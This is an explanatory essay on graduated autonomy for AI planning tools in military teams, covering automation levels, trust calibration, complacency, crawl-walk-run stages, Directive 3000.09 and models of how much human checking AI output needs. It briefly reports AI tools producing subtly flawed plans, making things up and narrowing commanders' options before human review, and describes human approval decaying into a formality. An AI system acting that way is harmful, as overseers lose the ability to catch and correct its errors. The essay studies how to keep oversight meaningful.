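# Graduated autonomy in human-machine teams: matching machine autonomy and decision speed to a leader's trust

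## Basic ideas of autonomy, trust and complacency

Graduated autonomy means raising or lowering, in stages, how much a machine may do without a person's approval, based on people's experience with it. The idea is part of the study of human-machine teams, in which people and machines share a task and depend on each other's work. Some military training programmes and proposals apply it to AI systems that help leaders plan and decide, using the same "crawl-walk-run" progression by which soldiers learn ordinary tasks. These programmes and proposals do not follow a single settled doctrine.

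An air commander's staff must work out which of a limited set of aircraft and weapons should strike each target. In DASH-2, a U.S. Air Force exercise covered in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the staff needed about 16 minutes to write three plans, while an AI tool wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the tool's plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

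According to the U.S. Department of War, two software vendors in the DASH-2 exercise each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need more than 100 hours to check one vendor's output. Relying on the staff's own plans would not be safer. The Department found the software about as accurate as people in DASH-2, and the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next exercise of the series, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the plans that people took around 19 minutes to write. Still, a tool with that record would produce about 180 bad plans in every 6,000, and they look much like the good ones. The commander can check every plan and lose most of the speed, approve every plan and accept the failures, or check only some. How much to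 check depends a good deal on which part of the work the machine is doing.

### Stages and levels of autonomy

A machine's level of autonomy is how much of a task it does without a person's approval, from offering information to acting alone. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential early scale of ten levels, from manual work to full automation. But a single number cannot distinguish a system that searches for targets by itself from one that fires at them by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refines this scale by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

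A small unit with one drone and one ground robot might have to find out whether there are enemy rocket launchers in a valley, and then get a closer look at them. The first step is to point the sensors. A soldier can steer the drone's camera by hand, or the drone can fly its own search pattern and turn its camera towards any radio signal it picks up. The soldier or the software then has to interpret the pictures. With little automation, the soldier has to work out what a blurred shape under a tree is, while with a lot of automation, software labels the shape a launcher, plots it on the map and estimates where it could be in an hour.

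Now the unit must choose how to send the ground robot in. The software might list every possible route, narrow the list to three, or suggest just one. Finally, the robot drives the route, either with a soldier controlling it the whole way or on its own, stopping for help only when a fallen tree blocks the track.

The unit could automate the search almost completely and still drive the robot by hand. Fielded systems also automate some functions more than others. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a U.S. Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a response, and low for carrying out the response, which a person controls.

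Their advice for battlefield systems is to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily if necessary, but to keep automation of the choice of action at a moderate level unless the software is extremely reliable, which they think it rarely is. When software only sorts information, the person can still see the raw data and has to weigh the options. If the software also weighs the options and recommends one, the user may stop looking for alternatives it didn't list. The advice is from 2007, and it is harder to defend for a planning tool whose output holds up twice as often as the staff's. Whether 97% is reliable enough depends on the consequences of failure in the other 3% of cases.

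Autonomy is also separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for AI software that carries out tasks for a user, ranks systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this view, a very capable agent that must ask before each step has less autonomy than a much weaker one that runs a narrow job unattended, so a higher level of autonomy is not evidence of a better machine. Graduated autonomy depends on this separation, which lets a leader widen what a tool may do without changing its software.

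### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The two differ in practice when the person does nothing. For example, if the soldier in charge of a ground robot is busy on the radio, the robot will stay still if it needs approval but keep driving if it is only supervised.

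*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the office of U.S. Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, includes full autonomy, where nobody can intervene, as a step beyond on-the-loop control. Its example is the ground-collision system on F-16 fighters, which takes control at the last possible instant before a crash, flies the aircraft clear and gives control back to the pilot.

The choice of loop affects decision speed, which is the time from receiving information to acting on it, including any time a person spends checking the machine. The eight seconds in DASH-2 covered only the time the tool took to write its ten plans. If the staff then spend ten minutes examining them, the team has taken ten minutes and eight seconds. According to the Air Force paper, a decision aid can slow a team down because its advice is one more thing to consider. When a person is on the loop, checking doesn't delay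 the action, but the person has to find any error before the machine finishes.

Human approval can also become a formality. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a congressional hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. A commander who approves a hundred plans a minute is only nominally in the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not settle how much judgement goes into any one approval.

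### Who changes the level

The level of automation can change during a task. In adaptive automation the system changes it, and in adaptable automation the person does. Suppose the soldier on the reconnaissance task starts to miss new symbols on the map. An adaptive system would detect the lapses and take over labelling targets. With an adaptable system, the soldier would notice the strain and hand over the labelling.

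Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list several possible triggers for adaptive systems to change their level of automation: critical events (such as a missile launch), measurements of the operator's performance, physiological signs of overload, predictions from a model of the operator, and mixtures of these. However, the system may switch when the operator does not expect it, and people who value their manual skill may refuse to let a computer decide when they use it. Adaptable automation is more predictable, but it gives a busy operator the extra job of deciding what to delegate. As a compromise, the system can ask permission to take over a task, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. These are the in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements applied to changes in the level of automation.

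A leader who gives a tool more latitude because their confidence in it has grown is using adaptable autonomy, since a person makes the choice. This is true even if a training programme spreads that choice over weeks instead of minutes. Good results for software that responds to an operator's workload therefore do not necessarily apply to a leader who responds to a feeling of confidence.

A leader should also consider factors other than confidence in the machine. The 2015 U.S. Air Force paper lists trust as one of five considerations, along with the chance to verify the machine's work as it happens, the risk, the need for abilities only the machine has, and how easily people can understand and predict it. A commander might trust a planning tool completely and still let it only recommend actions, because nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Against an incoming missile, the same commander might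 have to let a less familiar system act alone, because no person could react in time.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that the machine will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. Both are distinct from the machine's reliability, which is how often it gets a given task right under given conditions.

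In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude. Beliefs about a machine give rise to trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an aid but leave it switched off because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded staff officer may approve plans from a tool she doubts because she has no time to write her own. Counting approvals would therefore misjudge how much either of them trusts the machine.

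Lee and See group the information on which people base their trust in a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine has done and how dependably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A commander who has watched a tool write forty good plans knows something about its performance but may know nothing about its process. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile, and one conspicuous failure could undo the commander's trust in the tool.

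Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is at the task. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and it leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the machine can do, and it leads to disuse. For example, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

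A commander's trust in a machine should match its reliability in the current conditions, not just its average reliability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planning tool's output is sound 97% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog, and that three days in four are clear. Its output is then sound about 90% of the time overall. A commander who trusts it at 90% every day will trust it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in fog.

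Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust follows capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the machine can do barely changes the person's trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including those that come with a change in conditions. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. A soldier with high functional specificity might trust a drone's labelling of vehicles but doubt its choice of routes. Functional specificity matters a great deal for a leader who hands over work in stages, because a good record in analysing pictures is weak evidence of skill in choosing what to do.

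### Complacency, automation bias and situation awareness

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. An officer who checks one plan in fifty may be acting sensibly if the tool almost never errs and its errors do little harm, but recklessly if it fails one time in ten. A low rate of checking is therefore not evidence of complacency unless the machine's error rate is also known.

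Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the advice is wrong. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of trust in military AI, describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them, as when the drone's software fails to flag a launcher and nobody looks at the picture. In an error of commission, people act on a wrong recommendation, as when the staff send out the plan with the unsuitable sensor because the tool proposed it.

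Writers in this field use these terms loosely. Konaev and colleagues also apply "automation bias" to excessive trust in general, and the Air Force paper treats complacency as another name for over-trust. It is better to separate soldiers' beliefs about a machine from their behaviour towards it, because training might change what they say about the machine without changing how often they check it.

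Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Endsley's definition, which the Air Force paper adopts, these are three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. On the reconnaissance task, the soldier sees three launchers on the map, understands that they are within range of a friendly bridge, and expects them to fire and move before dark.

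Automation can supply all of this and still leave the soldier less aware, which the Air Force paper calls the out-of-the-loop problem. People who oversee automation are slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what. The paper attributes this to displays that give little feedback, people shifting from working things out to passively taking in information, and long spells of monitoring, which people do badly. A soldier on the loop can stop the ground robot at any moment, but must first notice that it has taken the wrong track.

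## How a crawl-walk-run programme works and how it differs from skills training

Soldiers learn to notice when a robot has taken the wrong track partly through practice, which the U.S. Army normally organises in three stages: crawl, walk and run. The exercises start out simple, slow and supervised, and progress to realistic ones at full speed. Programmes that let an AI system do more as confidence in it grows use the same stages to control the machine as well as to teach the soldiers.

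### Crawl-walk-run in Army doctrine

The U.S. Army's *Battle Focused Training* (2003), a field manual for unit leaders, describes the method in full. In the crawl stage, a trainer demonstrates the task, takes soldiers through it step by step and controls the surroundings. In the walk stage, soldiers work as crews or small units, with more realism and resources. In the run stage, they train together in conditions that simulate combat. A platoon learning to cross a river might begin with a model of the ground, then cross a shallow stream by day, and finish with a night crossing under simulated fire.

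The task and the standard stay the same throughout. The commander changes the conditions by varying their difficulty, the pace of work, the number of tasks trained and the number of people taking part. Soldiers move up when they meet the Army standard, not when the scheduled time runs out. Going from walk to run may take a single day or a series of training periods.

The manual applies the same stages to headquarters staffs. In the crawl stage, officers learn the staff's procedures and practise coordination between a few sections of one command post. In the walk stage, they operate a whole command post and review how well they planned. In the run stage, several headquarters train together, either at the same level of command or across levels from a corps to its brigades.

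Later doctrine keeps the method. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), commanders arrange events from simple to complex so that each ability builds on the last, and they rate a unit as trained, practised or untrained on each collective task. Under *ADP 7-0* (2019), which the Army replaced in 2024, leaders should be a stage ahead of their unit, so they should already be at the walk level when their soldiers enter an exercise at the crawl level.

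The stages in these manuals describe people. A rifle does the same thing in the run stage as it did in the crawl stage.

### From training stages to levels of autonomy

An AI programme can also vary how much the machine may do without approval and how long people spend checking its work. The idea of tying decision speed to a leader's trust does not seem to have a single author. The stages and the habit of raising the tempo as people improve come from Army doctrine. The Air Force's 2015 paper on autonomy adds trust as one consideration in how much freedom to give a machine, and Lee and See add the aim of matching trust to reliability. Writers at U.S. defence bodies have since described levels of autonomy for AI that a programme could use, but they do not make a leader's trust the reason for moving between levels.

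Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a ladder of five levels of autonomy. Both work at the National Defense University, but the views are their own. Assistive AI gathers data and makes recommendations, and advisory AI ranks options and shapes courses of action, but a person decides in both cases. A supervisory system carries out limited tasks while a person oversees it and can step in. Under conditional autonomy, the system chooses and acts within a defined set of missions, and people exercise their authority beforehand, when they design and authorise it. At the top level, a high-autonomy system directs itself in complex surroundings, and people oversee its strategy far from the moment of action.

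Annett and Giordano assign people a duty at each level of autonomy. Users of assistive AI must check its outputs, users of advisory AI must question its assumptions, and supervisors must review what the system is doing at fixed points. They think autonomy becomes dangerous mainly when people stop engaging with it. They would adjust the level to the mission and the risk. A high-risk task calls for more human involvement, and an urgent one can justify more autonomy, with safeguards. They argue from principle and report no trials of these graded levels.

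The Department of Defense's *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, a guide for teams that develop software, rejects fixed stages. It describes four patterns of use: tools that help a person with small tasks, agents that complete a defined job when a person starts them, groups of agents that coordinate under human supervision, and systems that keep improving themselves. The right amount of autonomy depends on the job rather than on how advanced the team is. For example, an experienced team might allow only simple tools near its encryption code while a group of agents manages its software releases, because a mistake in the encryption would do more harm.

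Yet the Department of Defense advises organisations not to use coordinated groups of agents unless they have succeeded with the simpler patterns. It says that "autonomy is earned through readiness, not granted through technology adoption". So an organisation needs experience before it gives a machine more autonomy, but that experience does not justify doing so for every function. A leader who follows this advice would increase a tool's autonomy one function at a time, and keep some functions at the lowest level permanently.

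### Three stages for an AI tool

The table illustrates the stages that a programme built from these parts could have. It is not any unit's published programme. Planted errors are mistakes that instructors add to the machine's output to see whether people catch them.

| | Crawl | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine may do | Draft plans that no unit acts on | Draft plans that a person must approve before use | Make listed, reversible changes by itself while a person watches |
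| What people check | Everything, against their own work | Known weak points, plus a random sample of the rest | Alerts as they appear, and a sample of changes afterwards |
| Decision speed | Slower than without the machine | Faster, but checking takes most of the time | Seconds for listed changes, walk-stage speed for everything else |
| What people must show to move up | They catch planted errors and can predict where the machine will fail | They still catch planted errors at full tempo, and rarely reject sound work | No higher stage, but they must keep passing unannounced tests |
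| What forces a step down | Errors that nobody can predict end the trial | A missed planted error, a new kind of error, unfamiliar conditions or a software change | The same events, or a lost data link, or a supervisor with too much to watch |

Suppose a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, is training to seize a river crossing, and its staff have an AI tool that drafts courses of action. A course of action is an outline plan of which units go where, when and why. The numbers in this example are invented.

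In the crawl stage, the staff spend six hours on their own plan and only then open the tool's draft. They plan first because the draft can shape how officers see a problem before they have thought about it, a danger that Annett and Giordano associate with advisory AI. Comparing the two plans takes another two hours, so a decision that used to take six hours now takes eight.

In return, the staff get a record of the tool's mistakes. Over 40 drafts, its road timings are always right, but five drafts route tanks over bridges that cannot hold them, and others misjudge what the enemy will do. Before each comparison, an officer writes down where she expects the draft to fail. If her predictions get better, she is learning how the tool works as well as how often it succeeds. The instructor also plants errors, such as allotting fuel for only half the journey. Once the staff catch these reliably,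 the tool's work on timings, fuel and routes moves to the walk stage. Its estimates of the enemy stay in the crawl stage because nobody can yet tell when they will be wrong.

In the walk stage, the staff spend an hour on the enemy estimate and let the tool draft the rest. The draft has twelve parts that each take ten minutes to check, so a full check would take two hours. Eight parts have a clean record. The staff check the other four every time, plus one of the eight at random, which takes 50 minutes. The commander spends 20 minutes choosing and approving a plan. The whole decision takes a little over two hours.

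Trust saves 70 minutes because nobody checks seven of the parts. Skipping those checks makes sense only while the tool remains as reliable on those parts as it has been.

In the third exercise, the instructor plants a route over a bridge that a flood has closed, and the engineer officer approves it. Route planning goes back to the crawl stage because the staff have become worse at checking the tool's routes, even though the tool has not become worse at planning them. In the crawl stage, the staff plot routes themselves before they look at the tool's. Timings stay in the walk stage.

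Some weeks later, the staff have worked through the earlier stages again, and the brigade rehearses the crossing at full speed. The commander has listed what the tool may do without approval: reroute supply convoys and change their departure times by up to 15 minutes. When simulated shelling blocks a road, the tool redirects a convoy within seconds, and an officer who sees the change on a screen can reverse it. The tool still needs approval to commit the reserve, move the boundary between two battalions or call for artillery, so it drafts a proposal and waits, as in the walk stage. If the opposing force jams the links that report where friendly units are, the tool is planning from old positions, so every change needs approval again until the links return.

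The commander should settle these triggers before the exercise. A staff under pressure are badly placed to notice that they have stopped checking.

### How this differs from learning a skill

An Army examiner can watch a soldier clear a jammed rifle and rate the task "GO" or "NO-GO". A programme for an AI tool has to measure whether people rely on the tool as much as its reliability warrants. This is harder to measure, and a simple success rate can hide a mismatch.

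For example, two staffs each receive 100 drafts, of which ten are bad. Staff A accept all of them and are right 90 times. Staff B reject eight of the bad drafts but also twelve good ones, so they are right 86 times. Staff A have the higher score, but they have shown only that the tool is good. If fog doubles the number of bad drafts and both staffs reject good and bad drafts at the same rates as before, Staff A are right 80 times and Staff B about 85 times. Instructors therefore need to measure both the share of bad drafts that a staff catch and the share of good drafts that they reject. The commander's confidence cannot replace either measure, because it could be the same in both staffs.

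The machine may change as the staff learn, because developers can use the staff's corrections to update its software. An update may improve the software, but it also puts the staff's knowledge of its weaknesses out of date. This makes it harder to follow the Army's advice that leaders should train a stage ahead of their unit, since no leader can have years of experience with newly released software, as a sergeant might with river crossings. The person who knows a tool's faults best could easily be a junior officer who uses it every day.

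Progress can also reverse in ordinary training. The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine lists turnover of key people, fading skills and new equipment among the causes of falling proficiency, and units may retrain a task or restart an exercise when they miss the standard. In those cases people have become worse at the task or never reached the standard. With an AI tool, a step back can be right even when nobody's ability has changed. A planning tool that works well over open farmland may work badly in a city, and a staff that returns to the walk stage at the edge of the city is using the programme properly. If senior commanders treat every step back as a failed test, officers will have a reason to hide problems that should lead to a step back.

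Software updates are a particular difficulty because an updated planning tool may look the same but fail in different situations. New equipment also interrupts skills training, but soldiers can see that a radio is new. For weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires further testing after a system changes to confirm that critical safety features still work and identify any new states in which the system can operate.

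A brigade could do something similar on a small scale for its planning tool. The staff would keep their old exercise problems, run the new version on them and compare its mistakes with those on record. If the mistakes are of the same kind, the tool stays at its current stage. If new kinds appear, the affected functions go back to the crawl stage. This check is weaker if the developers have trained the new version on the same problems. The officers can still use their skill in checking plans after an update, but the tool's clean record may no longer be valid.

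The U.S. Army's 2003 manual calls for exercises that confront soldiers with unexpected situations, favourable and unfavourable. This practice matters even more with an AI tool, because a good tool fails too rarely for people to learn how it fails. If 97% of a tool's drafts are sound, as with the best tool in the Air Force exercises, and each failure is independent of the others, staff who see 30 drafts have a 40% chance of never meeting a bad one and so getting no practice at catching errors.

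Planted errors provide that practice, but if a third of the drafts in an exercise are faulty, the staff may learn to doubt a tool that deserves more trust. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling the staff that errors are more common in the exercise than in real use, and showing them the tool's true record afterwards. In some sessions, instructors should also take the tool away without warning, so that the staff have to finish the plan by hand.

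### Planning by hand first

That last exercise assumes the staff know how to plan by hand. In Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Edward Olson and John Yanikov, instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College, argue that students need a sound grasp of the planning process before they speed it up with AI. They think an AI tool, like an inexperienced planner whose work nobody checks, can do a staff great harm. Officers must also understand a tool well enough to notice when its output drifts from the task or it makes things up.

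There is a good case for a stricter version of this view, which would keep AI away from a staff until they can carry out the whole process without it. An officer who has never worked out how long 60 vehicles take to cross a bridge is unlikely to notice an impossible timing in a draft. A staff that cannot plan without AI also cannot plan when the network fails, and cannot do the crawl-stage comparison, which begins with a plan of their own.

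Learning to plan well does not teach an officer how software fails. People make mistakes when they are tired or rushed, while an AI tool can produce a polished plan that rests on one absurd assumption. An experienced planner may even trust such a plan more because it looks professional. Officers who first use the tool at the end of a long course would have little time to learn how it fails.

The College, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, combines the two. It prepares officers to plan for brigades and larger forces, and its core courses cover military doctrine and the formal steps of planning. Instructors also introduce military and commercial AI tools early in the academic year. At first, classes discuss what AI might be useful for. Students then apply simple AI skills to particular steps of the planning process. In later exercises they build their own tools, including planning assistants and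 systems that draw answers from a chosen set of documents. One group mapped an adversary's critical capabilities and the links between them, to help planners find weak points to attack.

Students begin using AI while they are still learning to plan, and rely on it more as the course goes on. The stages at the College describe the students' skill with AI, not how much the AI may do without approval. Olson and Yanikov report that AI went from a rarely used tool to an everyday one as students became more comfortable with it, though comfort is not the same as calibrated trust. The two instructors describe successful projects but do not compare their students with officers who learned in a different order, so the case for this sequence rests on reasoning and teaching experience.

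A leader could apply the manual-first rule to one function at a time. Officers would show that they can plot a route by hand before the tool plots routes for them, even if they haven't yet mastered the rest of the process. Staff who spend months in the run stage get little practice at planning, and skills fade without practice, so the programme should also have them plan by hand every so often.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows at the top stage

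A commander's trust is not enough to move a weapon to the run stage. The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". The directive does not require a human in the loop, although it is often paraphrased that way.

Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them once switched on. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. Some homing missiles that find their target after launch still count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make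 it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets.

The Department of Defense permits both kinds. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they must verify that the design allows for human judgement in planning and employing the weapon. People may therefore be able to exercise much of that judgement when they plan an attack rather than at the moment of firing.

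Some autonomous weapons need no senior review, including those that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only materiel, such as incoming rockets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 text replaced a 2012 version, and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought it made the review process much clearer without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

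These rules differ from a programme in which autonomy grows with experience. Unless an exemption applies, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review even if its crew plan to begin in the semi-autonomous mode. Officials would have to approve the run stage before units received the weapon and commanders had used it in the field. Commanders can then use approved modes on the basis of their trust in the weapon, but they cannot add new ones. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can require another review. The military services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review that training periodically.

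The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the brigade's planning tool, which could redirect convoys by itself without any of these reviews. This leaves a gap, because a planning tool can narrow the options a commander considers, including which targets to strike, long before anyone fires. Annett and Giordano write that early uses of AI in surveillance and reconnaissance have already narrowed people's options this way before any human review began.

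If the tool were connected to a weapon that automatically fired at whatever target the tool chose, the combination would probably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. That definition is still disputed, and Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. As long as the tool only plans, other rules and the commander's judgement determine what it may do alone.

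## When confidence justifies faster decisions

A commander whose planning tool has worked well for months will be tempted to check it less and decide faster. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Checking a machine's output takes time.
- Time matters in combat.
- A reliable machine needs less checking.
- Experience with a machine reveals how reliable it is.

A leader who has grown confident in a machine should probably spend less time checking it, provided that confidence matches what experience has shown. A commander can feel sure of a tool because it writes fluent plans or because a respected colleague likes it, but neither is much evidence of how often it fails.

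### What the saved time is worth

A staff can spend less time checking a machine's work without trusting the machine more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested different ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. People found errors faster, with no meaningful change in accuracy, when the display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. If a staff halves the time each check takes and still catches as many errors, it saves as much time as it would by skipping half its checks.

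Staff also don't need to check every plan. In DASH-2, each vendor's thousands of solutions addressed only about 20 problems. Checking the three highest-ranked plans for each problem would mean reviewing about 60 plans, which would take an hour at a minute each. However, the ranking may favour faulty plans. For example, a route that ignores a closed bridge may rank first because it looks quicker than routes that avoid the bridge.

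The value of a faster decision depends on the operation. Neil Thurgood, a retired U.S. Army lieutenant general, expects decision speed to define future conflicts, according to DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026* (2026). That is plausible for missile defence, where a minute can decide the outcome. But if a river crossing cannot start until dark, finishing the order at noon instead of four helps only if someone uses the extra hours.

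Subordinate units can often use the time that a faster decision saves, and the Army's planning rule reserves two-thirds of the available time for them. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe an exercise in which their staff used AI to produce three complete brigade orders. Each took about 23 hours, which kept the staff within that rule. The officers most valued the time this gave the commander and staff to think.

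Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit*, a U.S. Army War College commentary, that the speed of a decision is easy to measure but its quality is not. A programme that records only how fast its staffs decide could count careless approval as progress. Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* warns that AI can accelerate error when trust in the machine grows faster than decision-makers' shared understanding.

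### A simple model of checking

Two formulas show what a staff gains and loses by checking less. They are an illustration, not a description of any real unit:

- Time spent = number of recommendations × share checked × time per check
- Errors passed = errors made × (1 − share checked × chance that a check catches an error)

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations an hour, and five of them are wrong. Checking a recommendation takes one minute and catches 80% of the wrong ones.

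| What the staff check | Time spent | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 minutes | 1 |
| A random fifth | 20 minutes | 4.2 |
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 5 |

Checking everything takes 100 minutes of work for each hour of output, so it needs two officers. Checking only a fifth of the output saves 80 of those minutes but lets through 3.2 more errors, or 25 minutes saved per extra error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost. If an error takes less than 25 minutes to fix, the staff save time overall by checking less. A convoy that leaves ten minutes late might fall below that threshold, but a strike on the wrong building does not, and its harm can't be measured well in minutes.

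Now suppose the tool makes only one error in 100. Checking a fifth still saves 80 minutes but lets through only 0.64 more errors, so the break-even point rises to 125 minutes lost per error. This supports the argument that a more reliable machine justifies less checking, but only for errors that lose less than 125 minutes each.

A staff can also catch more errors than it would by checking a random fifth of the recommendations. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, describes reviewers who check the outputs with the lowest stated confidence first. If the 20 recommendations with the lowest confidence contained four of the five errors, 20 minutes of checking would leave 1.8 errors instead of 4.2.

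High confidence justifies a faster decision only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 15 AI models. Recent models were generally better at this on customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

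### When trust weakens the check itself

Trust can change how many recommendations the staff check, and it may also change how well they check them. An officer who expects a plan to be sound can look at it for a full minute and miss the closed bridge. If growing trust cuts the catch rate from 80% to 40%, checking every plan still takes 100 minutes but lets three errors through instead of one. Checking a fifth of the plans lets 4.6 errors through. A log showing that an officer reviewed every plan would not reveal the drop in the catch rate.

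A falling catch rate also makes the tool look better, because the staff know only about the errors they find. If the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, they find two errors in 100 recommendations instead of four. The tool appears twice as reliable, which gives them a reason to trust it more and check it even less carefully.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, a company's proposal for AI agents that earn autonomy skill by skill, Weber and Taneja (2026) use a low rate of human corrections as evidence of competence when deciding whether to promote an agent. They acknowledge that the rate can also be low because a reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they propose planting occasional errors to measure directly how many the reviewer catches.

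Rare errors are harder to find. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Pfaff cites a stronger claim by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

This claim seems to need a condition. Under the model, a more accurate tool becomes more dangerous only if people also use it for more work, or for work where errors do more harm. A tool that makes one error in 100 passes at most one error even if nobody checks it, the same number as a tool that makes five errors and has all its work checked by staff. In *Flow-by-Flow*'s example of a review agency, AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.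 A commander who responds to good results by giving a tool a wider job could produce the same effect.

Lijo estimates the time lost to misplaced trust with a more detailed model, in which people choose how long to check the machine's work. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed error loses 600 minutes. Each minute of checking then has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the machine errs more than about 0.85% of the time.

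Above that rate, a person who knows the true error rate checks less as the machine improves, so the work gets faster but the share that goes out with an error stays at 0.85%. A person who thinks the machine errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted, provided the true error rate is above about 8.5%. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

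In Lijo's model, trusting the machine too much never leads a person to check more or miss fewer errors. This result does not depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, although the exact figures do. Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI reviewer in place of a person, so it does not show how officers would behave. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when given the true rate.

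### How little a clean record proves

People learn a tool's reliability only slowly from experience. Suppose a tool fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with such a record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The result, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of *n* clean runs would be below 5%.

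After 30 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and after 300 it could still be as high as 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule behind these figures as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications. A brigade that tested one draft a day would need ten months to reach 300. Lijo calculates that people would have to check 352 drafts and find no failures to show that a tool's failure rate is below the 0.85% threshold in his example.

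These figures assume that the staff would notice every failure. If they check a fifth of the drafts and catch 80% of the errors in those, they have only a 16% chance of catching any given error. The bound becomes 3/(0.16*n*). After 300 drafts with no known failure, it is about 6%, and the staff would need 1,875 such drafts to bring it down to 1%. If the staff check fewer drafts because the record has been good, they will therefore take longer to find out whether it still is.

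*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) objects that the rule ignores what people already know. Its example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and had reason to expect a similar rate from the new one. Including that knowledge lowers the bound to 0.11%.

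A commander with good evidence from a similar tool can make the same kind of argument and may need far fewer than 300 runs. That evidence must be relevant, however. A general impression that modern AI is very capable does not show how often a particular tool misjudges a bridge.

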